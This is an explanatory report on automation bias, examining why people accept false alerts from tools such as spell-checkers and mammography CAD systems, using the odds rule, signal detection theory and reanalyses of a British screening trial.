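# Why users accept false alerts from decision-support tools, especially on items they were already unsure about

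## What a false alert is and how its acceptance is measured

An alerting tool is software that marks items as possible targets and leaves the decision about each one to a person. Spell-checkers are the most familiar kind. Others mark suspicious patches on a mammogram, objects in airport luggage or doubtful lines of code. The mark is called an alert, though people who work with medical images usually say "prompt" and people who work with text or code say "flag".

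Suppose a spell-checker underlines the correctly spelled word "preventive" in red. The word starts to look odd to the writer, who has seen "preventative" about as often, so the writer hesitates and then changes it. The writer has accepted a false alert, which is an alert on an item that is not a target.

Changing "preventive" to "preventative" does no harm, since both spellings are correct, so one could ask whether it is an error. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) reports a study in which 47 people edited passages with a simulated spell-checker, and it counts errors in two ways. Under the first, changing a correct word is an error only if the result is a misspelling, so "preventative" passes. Under the second, changing any correct and appropriate word is an error, whatever the result. The second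 count is the useful one here because it records whether the person treated a non-target as a target.

The same behaviour can do serious harm in other settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People there accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong.

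### Four outcomes and one threshold

An item either is a target or is not, and the tool either marks it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes: a correct alert (true positive), a false alert (false positive), a correct silence (true negative) and a missed target (false negative). A single sentence can contain two of them. In a University of Pittsburgh proofreading experiment reported by the San Mateo Daily Journal, students received a business letter with the line "Bales has proven himself in similar rolls." Microsoft Word treated the surname as a plural and proposed changing "has" to "have", a false alert. It also missed a target by leaving "rolls" unmarked when the correct word was "roles".

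Two numbers summarise how well a tool performs. Sensitivity is the share of targets it catches, and specificity is the share of non-targets it correctly passes. The tool estimates the probability that an item is a target and alerts when the estimate exceeds a fixed level, the alerting threshold. Lowering a given tool's threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the tool catches more targets but also flags more non-targets.

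Gadala and colleagues simulated a spell-checker that shows the trade-off between false alerts and misses. In each easy passage, they chose 38 words, 13 of them misspelled. The more sensitive setting marked all 13 misspellings but also 9 of the 25 correct words. The more specific setting marked only 3 correct words but missed 6 misspellings. Both settings made nine errors, so the choice between them depends on whether six extra false alerts are worse than six misses.

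### Why most alerts can be false

Most of a tool's alerts can be false even when it classifies nearly every item correctly. If 10 of 1,000 items are targets, a tool that flags 90% of targets (its sensitivity) and 5% of non-targets (a specificity of 95%) will produce 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones.

| | Tool alerts | Tool stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Non-targets | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
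| All items | about 59 | about 941 | 1,000 |

The tool classifies about 95% of the items correctly, but only 9 of its roughly 59 alerts, or about 15%, fall on targets. There are 99 times as many non-targets as targets, so a small error rate among non-targets produces more alerts than a high success rate among targets.

Raising the share of correct alerts much would take a large change in either the tool's false-alert rate or how common targets are. For half the alerts to be right at the same sensitivity, the tool could mark only 9 of the 990 non-targets, a false-alert rate of about 0.9% instead of 5%. If instead 100 of the 1,000 items were targets, the original tool would produce 90 correct alerts and 45 false ones, so two alerts in three would be right. Alerts from the same software therefore warrant quite different treatment in a screening clinic, where nearly everyone is healthy, than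 in a clinic whose patients already have symptoms.

The false-alert rate is the share of non-targets that the tool marks, which is 5% in the table. It is easily confused with the share of alerts that are false, which is about 85%. A vendor who quotes the 5% and a user who complains that most alerts are false may both be right. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often an alert appears on a target than on a non-target, here 90% divided by 5%, or 18. An alert is therefore strong evidence, but how much it should change a user's judgment depends on what the user believed beforehand.

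Gadala (2017), in *Automation Bias*, a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, points out that test sessions for decision-support tools usually contain far more targets than ordinary work does. Participants therefore have better reason to accept an alert than they would at work, so a high acceptance rate in the laboratory need not mean that people accept alerts as often in practice.

### Commission and compliance

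The standard terms for these errors come from research on cockpit automation. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied pilots and students in simulated flight and divided the errors that automation produces into omission and commission errors. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error is following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

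One of Skitka's experiments measured both missed events and acceptance of wrong recommendations. Eighty students tracked a moving circle with a joystick while also watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid made a recommendation that conflicted with the gauges or the map, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these six recommendations.

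Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* separates two responses to a tool, compliance and reliance, either of which may or may not end in error. Compliance is the response to an alarm, whether true or false, and reliance is the response to silence, when the system indicates that all is well (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) write in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that undue compliance leads to errors of commission and undue reliance leads to errors of omission.

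The two responses can reasonably differ. In the table above, an alert is right about 15% of the time, while silence is right about 99.9% of the time. A sensible user of that tool would rely heavily on its silences and treat its alerts with caution, and a single score for "trust in the tool" would hide this difference. Accepting a false alert is a matter of compliance and commission, which the rest of this report covers.

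Skitka's definition needs some loosening to fit, however. Her students had gauges that they knew to be accurate, so following the aid meant neglecting better evidence. The writer with "preventive" has only a weak impression that the word was fine, as is normal for a doubtful item (one on which the user is close to undecided before seeing any alert). Alberdi and colleagues' wording covers this case because it requires only that the person complied with an incorrect warning.

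The umbrella term for this behavior is automation bias, which authors define differently. Kahn and colleagues define it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Gadala and colleagues object to such definitions because they assume one cause, over-reliance or complacency, and so may overlook others. It seems better to define automation bias by its result, as making errors with a tool's help that one would not have made without it. This definition leaves open whether the writer was lazy, hurried, or reasonably giving weight to a tool that is usually right about spelling.

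### Comparing the same item with and without the alert

Whether a writer would have made a change without the alert is hard to measure. Some writers would have changed "preventive" even with no red line under it, and counting everyone who changed the underlined word attributes their changes to the tool.

Suppose 100 writers see the word underlined and 30 change it, while 100 similar writers see it without the underline and 12 change it. The alert then accounts for about 18 of the 30 changes. In general, the effect of a false alert on an item is the share of people who treat the item as a target when the alert is present, minus the share who do so when it is absent. This is a net figure, so if the underline also makes a few suspicious writers leave the word alone when they would otherwise have changed it, somewhat more than 18 writers changed the word because of the alert.

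Subtracting the unaided error rate matters most for doubtful items, because those are the ones people get wrong without help. For example, 2% of writers might change an easy word without a flag and 20% with one, while 30% might change a hard word without a flag and 48% with one. The flag adds 18 percentage points in both cases, although the flagged rates alone would suggest that it does more than twice as much damage on the hard word. The comparison also depends somewhat on the scale. Among writers who would otherwise have left the word alone, the flag misleads 18% on the easy word and 26% on the hard one. A claim that people accept more false alerts on doubtful items is therefore hard to assess without knowing the unaided error rate and which of these scales was used.

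Skitka's experiment has this comparison for omissions but not for commissions because, according to the report, a commission error is possible only when there is an aid to follow. That is true by Skitka's definition, but Skitka could still have counted how often students without the aid pressed a button when no response was needed. The missing comparison probably matters little in that study, since few people would respond to a gauge that is plainly in its safe zone. But the unaided rate can be high for a borderline shadow on an X-ray or an odd-looking word, and leaving it out could change the conclusion.

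Other common measures listed in Gadala's thesis also have problems. They include how often a user agrees with the tool and how much a user's performance differs between correct and incorrect advice. Agreement alone is weak evidence of influence, because two competent judges often agree without influencing each other. Comparing correct with incorrect advice means comparing different items, and tools tend to err on the harder ones. Gadala and colleagues imitated this tendency in their spell-checker. In the easy passages, the sensitive setting falsely marked 5 of the 7 correct words in the two harder spelling classes but only 2 of the 11 in the easiest class. A comparison of marked and unmarked words there would partly measure how hard the words were.

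The obvious way to get the "without" judgement is to ask each person for a decision, show the alert, and ask again. This is efficient and shows who changed their mind. One weakness is what Gadala's thesis calls the "second look" effect: people sometimes change an answer because they have had longer to think, and the change is wrongly attributed to the alert. Researchers have dealt with this by hiding the original material after the advice appears, or by checking whether a change went in the direction the tool advised. But hiding the material makes the task less like real work, and some people who change their answer after more thought will happen to agree with the tool.

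The other weakness is that knowing an alert is coming can change the first answer. Alberdi and colleagues describe users who would normally act on a borderline item but, when they have a tool, wait to see what it marks. If the tool then marks a harmless item, the user switches to "target", and this is recorded as accepting a false alert, even though the same person working alone would have called the item a target from the start. Gadala tested this idea with eye-care clinicians who used a glaucoma risk calculator, telling only some of them in advance that advice would follow. Based on that experiment, Gadala argues in the thesis for comparing people who receive advice with a control group who receive none.

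A control group avoids both problems by measuring how often people misjudge an item unaided. But it doesn't show whether a particular person who accepted a false alert had been unsure about that item. Finding that out requires asking before the alert appears, which has the drawbacks just described, so any study of doubt and false alerts has to accept one of these limitations.

### Doubt, difficulty and the tool's confidence

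Discussions of "uncertain" items often fail to distinguish the user's doubt, the item's difficulty and the tool's confidence. Doubt is specific to one person at one moment, and an experimenter can estimate it by asking for a confidence rating before the alert. Item difficulty is the share of users who judge an item wrongly. It is a tempting substitute for doubt because it can be calculated from a control group's answers, without any confidence ratings.

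Difficulty is an imperfect measure of uncertainty. Gadala warns in a thesis that the two may not be the same phenomenon, though writers often use the words interchangeably. If half of all writers misspell a word, they might all be guessing, or half might be certain of the right spelling and the other half equally certain of a wrong one. In the second case, the word is very difficult but nobody is in doubt. A nervous speller can also hesitate over a word that almost everyone gets right. Ability complicates this further, since a word that stumps a weak speller may be easy for a strong one. Gadala and colleagues measured ability separately from the editing task, by giving each participant a thirty-word dictation.

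The tool's stated confidence comes from the software's estimate of how likely an item is to be a target. A plain red underline hides most of this information, because an item just over the threshold looks the same as one far beyond it. Some tools show more. Gadala's thesis mentions a mammography aid that varies the size of its marks, partly to indicate confidence. Even when a tool displays its confidence accurately, that confidence may be high on an item the user is unsure about, or the reverse. A grammar checker could give a very high score to changing "Bales has" to "Bales have", while a reader who knows that Bales is one man would be certain the change was wrong.

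## How an alert tips a doubtful judgement

The reader who is sure that "Bales has" is correct overrules the grammar checker, while the writer who was unsure about "preventive" accepts the red underline. A person who weighed every alert perfectly would also reject alerts on clear items and accept some on doubtful ones, so the writer's choice isn't necessarily a sign of gullibility.

### The odds rule

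Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, fixes how far an alert should move a judgement. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that an item is a target divided by the chance that it is not. A 30% chance, for instance, is odds of 30 to 70. The rule is:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

A tool that marks 80% of targets and 20% of non-targets has a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose a user looks at 1,000 items and thinks each has a 30% chance of being a target. If the user is right, 300 of them are targets. The tool marks 240 of these and 140 of the 700 non-targets, so 240 of its 380 alerts, or 63%, are correct. An alert therefore raises the odds that an item is a target from 300:700 to 240:140, a fourfold increase.

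Suppose also that the user treats an item as a target whenever the chance that it is one is above 50%. That is the sensible cutoff if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm.

| Chance before the alert | Chance after the alert | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | None |
| 10% | 31% | None |
| 20% | 50% | On the borderline |
| 30% | 63% | Flips to "target" |
| 40% | 73% | Flips to "target" |
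| 60% | 86% | None, since the user would have acted anyway |

An alert changes the user's judgement only on items they initially thought were 20% to 50% likely to have a real problem. Below 20%, the alert is too weak to change their mind, and above 50%, they already agree with it. A perfect reasoner using this tool would therefore switch to accepting a false alert only within that range.

Accepting every alert is the right policy for items with a 30% chance of being targets, even though many of the alerts are wrong. Without the tool, the user would pass all 1,000 such items and miss 300 targets. Accepting every alert produces 140 false alarms and 60 misses, a total of 200 errors. On 1,000 items with a 10% chance of being targets, the same policy also produces 200 errors (180 false alarms and 20 misses), but ignoring the tool would produce only 100.

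So people can accept more false alerts on doubtful items without being biased. To demonstrate a bias, an experiment would need to show that people accept alerts they should reject under the odds rule, such as those on items at 10%, or that they revise their judgements by more than the likelihood ratio justifies.

The range of cases in which an alert should change the decision depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A radiologist reading screening mammograms would recall a woman for more tests even if the chance of cancer were below 50%. If the cutoff were 5%, an alert from the same tool would change the decision on cases that started between about 1.3% and 5%. A radiologist could therefore be nearly certain that a shadow was harmless and still be right to recall the woman after an alert. "Doubtful" has to mean close to the cutoff for acting, which may be far from 50%.

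A better tool has a wider band. With a likelihood ratio of 18, as in the earlier table of 1,000 items, an alert flips the judgement on any item with an initial probability between about 5% and 50%. An alert from a better tool can therefore change even a perfect reasoner's judgement on items that were less doubtful, although such a tool usually gives fewer false alerts.

Radiologists sometimes use an alert as evidence when a case is unclear. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports what mammogram readers said as they thought aloud while using CAD, software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. One reader said of an unclear case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but that she would probably recall the patient because she had seen the prompt. The area did not look like a mass to her, but the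 breast tissue was dense and difficult to read.

The tool's designers meant prompts only to draw attention to places a reader might have overlooked, and readers were instructed to judge each marked feature for themselves. But if prompts appear more often on cancers than on harmless tissue, a prompt is some evidence that the marked feature is cancer. In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues point out that telling readers to disregard whether a prompt is present could mean telling them to make worse decisions than they are capable of. Whether this reader was right to change her mind depends on how strongly a prompt indicates cancer in that kind of case, a number the odds rule requires but does not provide.

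### An alert as a lower bar for evidence

Psychologists usually describe the same process with signal detection theory, which treats a judgement as a comparison between evidence and a cutoff. Every item gives the user an impression of how much it resembles a target. Targets give stronger impressions on average than non-targets, but the two ranges overlap, so some harmless shadows look worse than some cancers. The user picks a cutoff and calls everything above it a target.

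The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") describes how well a user can tell targets from non-targets. It is the distance between the average target and the average non-target, in units of their common spread. With a d′ of 2 and a cutoff halfway between the averages, a user catches 84% of targets and mistakes 16% of non-targets for targets. With a d′ of 1, the figures are 69% and 31%.

An alert changes where the user's cutoff should be. Donald Robinson and Robert Sorkin proposed in 1985 that a user keeps two cutoffs, a lenient one for items the tool has marked and a strict one for items it has not. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe this "contingent criterion" model as the usual account of how people work with yes-or-no alerts. The alert changes the user's judgement on items whose evidence falls between the user's ordinary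 cutoff and the lenient one, which are the same doubtful items described by the odds rule.

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to the experiment in *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives formulas for the ideal cutoff when both kinds of error cost the same. If p is the chance that a marked item is a target, before the user takes their own impression into account, then:

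β = (1 − p) / p

c = ln(β) / d′

Here β is how strongly the user's own evidence must favour "target" before they should answer "target", and c is the position of the cutoff relative to the halfway point. If half of all items are targets and the tool has the 80% and 20% rates used above, then p is 0.8 and β is 0.25. The user should then call a marked item a target unless their own impression favours "non-target" by at least four to one.

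Because the formula divides by d′, people who are worse at the task should move their cutoff further. The chance that a perfect user calls a non-target a target is the area under the non-target curve to the right of the cutoff, or Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formulas give the following results for two users of the same tool.

| | Better user (d′ = 2) | Weaker user (d′ = 1) |
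|---|---|---|
| Ideal cutoff after an alert | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| Non-targets called targets, without the tool | 16% | 31% |
| Non-targets called targets, when falsely marked | 38% | 81% |
| Non-targets called targets, averaged over marked and unmarked | 11% | 19% |

A false alert raises the better user's error rate on that item by 22 percentage points and the weaker user's by 50. Both users are following the ideal policy, and both make fewer errors overall than they would alone, because the tool correctly leaves 80% of non-targets unmarked and the absence of an alert makes users stricter about those items. An experimenter who looked only at the falsely marked items would correctly find that the tool did a great deal of harm there, especially to people who found the task hard, but this would not show that anyone had used the tool badly.

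Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to flight decks, power plants and other places where an automatic monitor alerts a human one. According to the handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues, they concluded that tuning the automatic monitor as if it worked alone does not always give the best results from the two together.

### How people compare with the ideal

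Bartlett and McCarley measured how far people using a decision aid fall short of the ideal. In three experiments, 113 people looked at images made of blue and orange dots and judged which colour was more common. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, so the split was close. Everyone judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that gave its answer, "orange" or "blue", before the image appeared. Participants knew the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every image whether their own answer was right.

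People were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. They would have done better by always copying the aid. A perfect user would have done better still, by overruling the aid when the dots clearly contradicted it.

This happened because people moved their cutoffs too little. After the aid said "orange" (the equivalent of an alert), the ideal cutoff was −1.19 on average, while Bartlett and McCarley estimated the actual one at −0.54. In terms of the odds rule, people treated the aid's judgement as if it multiplied the odds by about 3, when it multiplied them by about 13. Those cutoffs imply that a typical participant called roughly 30% of falsely marked images targets, compared with about 14% when working alone. An ideal user would have called about 55% of them targets. Compared with an ideal user, then, people accepted too few false alerts, because they gave too little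 weight to alerts in general.

That conclusion assumes that people were shifting a cutoff, but they might instead have followed the aid on some fraction of images and ignored it on the rest. People who shift a cutoff still overrule the aid when what they see strongly contradicts it, so they accept false alerts mainly on images they are unsure about. If they were simply deferring on a fraction of images, they would be as likely to accept a false alert on an image they found easy as on one they found hard.

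These explanations fitted the data from the dot experiments about equally well. Bartlett and McCarley preferred cutoff-shifting because the deference model worked only if people's willingness to defer was spread evenly from never to always, which seemed implausible. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, then tested both models on a task in which people classified numerical readings, giving some participants an easier version and others a harder one. The best fit was a mixture in which people switch at random between shifting their cutoff and deferring outright. If that is right, doubt explains only some accepted false alerts, and people accept others on items they could have judged well on their own.

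People also underuse aids in more realistic tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated this finding in simulated security screening. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people who compared faces with an aid came closest to the least efficient strategies the study considered.

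Difficulty seems to make the shortfall worse. *Leaving money on the table* reports an experiment in which 127 people worked with aids of differing reliability on tasks of differing difficulty. Their results fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. A perfect user would rely on the aid more in both conditions, but people did not rely on it enough. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, found that people came closer to the ideal as the aid's reliability fell, but only because the ideal use of a nearly useless aid is to ignore it.

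This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that people are generally too ready to accept alerts when they are unsure. In *Leaving money on the table*, each participant had a task that was either hard or easy throughout. Someone who meets a few hard items among many easy ones, as a proofreader or a radiologist does, might respond differently.

In another experiment, people made the opposite mistake. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022), 28 radiologists estimated the chance that a woman had breast cancer without seeing her mammogram. They knew how common cancer was among the patients (0.5% or 5%), how often the CAD system caught cancers, how often it gave false alarms, and whether it had marked this mammogram as positive. Their estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high. Cancer prevalence had no statistically detectable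 effect on their estimates.

Twenty-five people with no medical role did the same task and overestimated by 37 points on average. They also chose to recall the patient on 83% of trials when the system's result was positive and 38% when it was negative. By the odds rule, the true chance of cancer after a positive result ranged from 0.5% to 51% in these trials, depending on the numbers on the screen.

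Recalling a woman who has a small chance of cancer may be sensible, since missing a cancer is so much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. But extreme caution cannot explain everything these participants did. On some trials the system caught every cancer and had reported none, so the chance of cancer was zero, yet people still recalled patients at high rates. Those recalls followed negative results, so they were not accepted false alerts. They show that people misread the statistics. The evidence that people give positive results too much credit comes from the inflated estimates.

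The dot experiments and the CAD experiment may conflict less than they appear to. Half of the dot images were targets, so a user who started at 50% and moved only part of the way towards 93% ended up too low. Cancer was rare in the CAD trials, so the correct answer usually stayed low even after a positive result, and anyone who neglected the prevalence ended up too high. The same person could make both errors. Screening is much more like the CAD trials in this respect, and so is most proofreading, where the great majority of words are correct. But the participants in the CAD study saw no images, so they had no impression of their own for an alert to tip.

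### When the average likelihood ratio misleads

The calculations so far all used the same likelihood ratio for the tool on every item. Real tools are more accurate on some items than on others, and they may be less accurate on the items that users also find hard.

Suppose 80% of targets and 80% of non-targets are clear, and the rest are doubtful. Suppose also that a tool flags 95% of clear targets and 5% of clear non-targets, but 70% of doubtful targets and 35% of doubtful non-targets.

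| | Targets marked | Non-targets marked | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear items (80%) | 95% | 5% | 19 |
| Doubtful items (20%) | 70% | 35% | 2 |
| All items | 90% | 11% | about 8 |

A user who thinks a doubtful item has a 25% chance of being a target has odds of 1 to 3. If the user multiplies those odds by 8 after an alert, based on the tool's overall record, the chance rises to 73% and the user acts. The correct multiplier is 2, which gives a 40% chance, so the user should leave the item alone.

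A user who assumes a ratio of 8 will let an alert flip their judgement on any item that starts between about 11% and 50%. If the true ratio is 2, alerts should flip only items between 33% and 50%, so the user wrongly accepts alerts on items between 11% and 33%, even while applying the odds rule correctly. On 1,000 doubtful items at 25%, accepting every alert produces about 262 false alarms and 75 misses, or 337 errors, while ignoring the tool would produce 250.

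The tool's false alerts also fall mostly on doubtful items, where they do this damage. These items make up a fifth of the total but receive 7 of every 11 false alerts. The average weight of 8 is also wrong for clear items, where alerts deserve more, but that matters less because the user has usually already judged those items correctly.

Nothing in the example requires laziness or blind faith. The user has an accurate figure for the tool's performance and applies the right formula. The mistake is to use a figure for all items on an item that is not typical. Most users would have little choice, since an overall hit rate and false-alarm rate are what a vendor is likely to quote, and a user who keeps score will mostly be scoring clear items. (How people learn to trust a tool from such experience is a separate question, for a later section.)

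In statistical terms, the user has wrongly assumed independence. Multiplying by the overall ratio is correct only if, within targets and within non-targets, the tool's alerts are unrelated to how the item looks to the user. If a tool and a radiologist both react to the same patch of dense tissue, the alert partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen.

Radiologists seem to make this mistake. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists treated AI predictions and their own information as statistically independent. They also gave the predictions too little weight overall, as people did in the dot experiments.

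These two errors can offset each other, because a general reluctance to believe the tool can protect the user from its weakness on doubtful items. If the user at 25% discounted the average ratio of 8 in the same proportion as the participants in the dot experiments did, the alert would multiply the odds by about 2.6, and the user would arrive at 46%. This is close to the correct 40%, and the user would rightly leave the item alone.

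It would be unwise to count on the errors cancelling out. A user who discounts all alerts also loses the benefit of correct alerts on clear items, and in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues the AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. But the example suggests some caution about the finding that people underuse aids. In the dot experiments, a random process generated the aid's errors regardless of how the image looked, so images that were hard for the participant were no harder for the aid, and the overall ratio was the correct one to use. If a tool's errors cluster on hard items, some apparent underuse could be justified.

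### Errors that the tool and its user share

It is therefore important to measure how often tools and users go wrong on the same items. Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues studied this in 2003 with a probability model of a mammogram reader working with CAD, drawing on earlier work on computer systems that run two different programs to check each other. According to the handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues, the main lesson is that average error rates can be a poor guide to the pair's performance. How often the tool fails on cases the reader would also get wrong matters more.

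A reader and a tool will miss more of the same cancers if they find the same cases difficult. If each misses 10% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same cancer 1% of the time. Suppose instead that all their misses fall among a difficult fifth of cancers, and that each independently has a 50% chance of missing any one of these. Each still misses 10% overall, so their separate records look the same as before, but both now miss the same cancer 5% of the time.

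The clearest data come from a British trial that Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed in a 2005 paper. Fifty experienced readers judged 180 cases, 60 with cancer and 120 without, once with CAD and once without. Without CAD, they failed to recall 14% of the cancers that the tool had marked in the right place and 57% of those it had not. The tool could not have influenced these decisions, because the readers did not see its output, so the difference arose from some cancers being harder for both the readers and the tool.

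By the same counts, the tool correctly marked the cancer in 75% of all unaided readings of cancer cases. That average would have misled someone who needed help, because the tool marked the cancer in 86% of the readings where the reader recalled the patient but in only 42% of those where the reader missed the cancer.

This finding concerns missed cancers, but it has some bearing on false alerts because the likelihood ratio depends on how often the tool marks targets as well as how often it marks non-targets. If a tool catches half the share of targets among items its users find hard that it catches among other items, but marks the same share of non-targets, the likelihood ratio of an alert on a hard item is half as large. Data on missed cancers cannot show whether the tool also marks a larger share of non-targets among hard items, which was the assumption behind raising that rate from 5% to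 35% in the worked example.

The normal cases in the trial test this directly, and the result is much weaker. Readers working alone wrongly recalled 15.5% of the normal cases on which the tool had placed no prompt and 18.9% of those on which it had placed at least one. The odds of a reader making an error on a normal case were about 1.3 times as high if the tool had also made one, compared with about 8 times as high for cancers.

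This comparison may understate the overlap. The tool put at least one prompt on about 99 of the 120 normal cases, so the "falsely marked" label does little to distinguish the difficult ones. A case also counts as falsely marked wherever the prompt falls. If a reader worried about a shadow in the left breast and the tool marked a harmless speck in the right, the trial would still record a shared error. A proper test would compare the reader and the tool on each suspicious feature.

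The small difference could equally be due in part to which cases happened to be in the trial. Only about 21 normal cases had no prompt, and a few unusually easy ones among them could have produced the gap. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated 50 readers' decisions about the same mammogram as independent evidence. The fact that several readers got the same case wrong also doesn't prove that they were all unsure about it, since some may have been confident.

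For mammography, there is strong evidence that the tool helped less on cancers that readers found hard, but only slight evidence that it raised more false alerts on normal cases they found hard. These data do not confirm the 35% assumed in the worked example. The overlap between false alerts and the cases users find hard could be larger or smaller for spelling, code or newer imaging software, and would need measuring for each tool.

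Users can't easily measure how much false alerts sway their doubtful judgements. Alberdi and colleagues argue in their handbook chapter that experience teaches readers to recognise when a tool tends to fail, but does so best where the readers are reliable and need the tool least. A proofreader can see at once that a flag on a familiar surname is wrong, and soon learns to dismiss flags on surnames. But when the tool wrongly flags a word the proofreader is unsure how to spell, the proofreader may never discover the error and may count the flag as correct.

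## False prompts in mammography and other medical images

Researchers can study the effect of a false alert by showing an expert the same X-ray with and without the tool's marks. The British CAD trial did this with 50 readers from the national breast screening programme, each of whom read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. They read every case twice, each time on film and as a paper printout, and the printout carried the tool's prompts in one of the two readings. They then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

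On average, readers caught about as many cancers with CAD prompts as without them and recalled about as many healthy women, with no statistically significant difference. The simplest explanation was that they ignored the prompts. That would have been understandable, since in one study the tool placed an average of about two prompts on each case, and most were false.

Alberdi and colleagues (2005) argue against this explanation by looking only at decisions that changed between a reader's two readings of the same cancer. When the tool had marked the cancer correctly, 147 of these decisions were better with prompts and 113 were worse. When the tool had missed the cancer, 73 were better and 89 were worse. The prompts helped on some cases and hurt on others, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

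In the same paper, seeing the prompts did not significantly change the rate of wrong recalls on normal cases with at least one false prompt, which is evidence against the view that false prompts cause many false recalls. On the few normal cases that the tool had left unmarked, the rate fell significantly, by six percentage points. Readers seem to have taken the absence of prompts as reassurance.

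However, looking only at the recall decision for a whole case can hide accepted false prompts. A reader who has already decided to recall a woman because of something in one breast might also accept a false prompt in the other, and the recall decision would stay the same.

### What readers did with individual marks

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the trial's paper forms to examine individual features. Readers had marked the position of each feature they noted on these forms and scored its suspiciousness from 1 to 5. For each case, the researchers traced the tool's prompts and an expert's record of the true cancers onto a transparency, then laid it over every reader's form. They treated a score of 3 or more as "suspicious" because it would probably lead to a recall.

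This allowed them to compare how readers treated the same patch of tissue when they could and could not see the prompt on it.

| | Change in the chance of marking the area at all | Change in the chance of calling it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| False prompts | +12.3 points | +4.9 points |
| True prompts | +2.8 points | +2.8 points |

Readers clearly did not ignore the prompts, but the 12.3 points overstate how often they accepted false ones, because a mark scored 1 or 2 means only that the reader noted the area and was not very worried about it. The second column is a closer measure of acceptance. If 100 readers looked at a harmless area, about five more would call it suspicious with a false prompt than without one.

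The apparently greater influence of false prompts in the table, which Alberdi and colleagues point out, is weaker than it looks because true prompts had much less room to change readers' decisions. Without help, readers failed to recall only 14% of the correctly marked cancers. If they overlooked individual cancer features at the same rate, true prompts could have added at most 14 percentage points, and they added a fifth of that. If readers working alone called 5% of harmless areas suspicious, false prompts could have added up to 95 points, and they added about a twentieth of that.

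By this estimate, true prompts were more persuasive than false ones. The 14% refers to whole cases, and readers probably overlooked a larger share of individual features. But even if they overlooked 40%, true prompts would have changed 7% of the judgements that were open to change, still slightly more than false prompts did.

Chance could also explain some of the difference. The lower confidence bounds on the two increases in suspicion are 3.4 points for false prompts and 0.8 for true ones. A rough calculation from these bounds suggests that chance could easily produce a gap as large as the one between 4.9 and 2.8. The gap in marking, 12.3 against 2.8, is too big to arise that easily by chance.

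A more serious limitation is that the researchers analysed only mammograms of women with cancer, whereas nearly all false prompts in screening fall on the mammograms of healthy women. A reader who has just found a real cancer might be quicker to suspect a second area, or might stop caring about it because the woman will be recalled anyway. It is hard to say which way this would bias the result.

Accepting a false prompt also does less harm in a woman who needs to be recalled. In the reanalysis, readers recalled a woman with cancer without correctly identifying the cancer 196 times with CAD and 196 times without it. So the extra suspicion did not lead to more recalls for the wrong reason. But this count excludes readers who accepted a false prompt and also found the cancer, so it does not show how often false prompts contributed to a recall.

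The researchers estimated how the effect of a prompt varied with the difficulty of the feature and the ability of the reader, which is close to asking whether prompts have more effect when readers are unsure. For a reader of average ability, a correct prompt on a cancer feature that 40% of readers misjudged raised the chance of calling it suspicious by 10 to 20 percentage points. Prompts gave little or no benefit on easy features.

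The odds rule predicts this pattern, with the largest effect on judgements that could go either way. False prompts may well have their largest effect on harmless areas that are moderately hard to judge, but the analysis did not test this because it covered only true prompts on cancers.

The best 10% to 20% of readers, however, did slightly worse on moderately difficult cancer features when the tool had marked them correctly. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts may distract these readers, or that the readers may have become less suspicious of marginal features with prompts after seeing so many false ones.

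### Drawing attention or settling doubt

The reanalysis discusses two ways a false prompt could lead a reader to call a harmless area suspicious. The prompt may make the reader examine an area they would otherwise have passed over, which they then misjudge. Or the reader may have already seen the area and been unsure about it, and the prompt leads them to decide that it is suspicious.

Prompts are meant to draw attention, but a tool that makes readers examine more areas also gives them more chances to mistake something harmless for cancer. A reader can make this mistake without trusting the tool at all, since they might have made it alone if they had happened to look at the same spot.

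Of the ways a prompt can influence a reader, only settling a doubt requires the reader to have been unsure about the area already. A reader who has overlooked an area has no opinion about it before the prompt appears, so any doubt comes afterwards.

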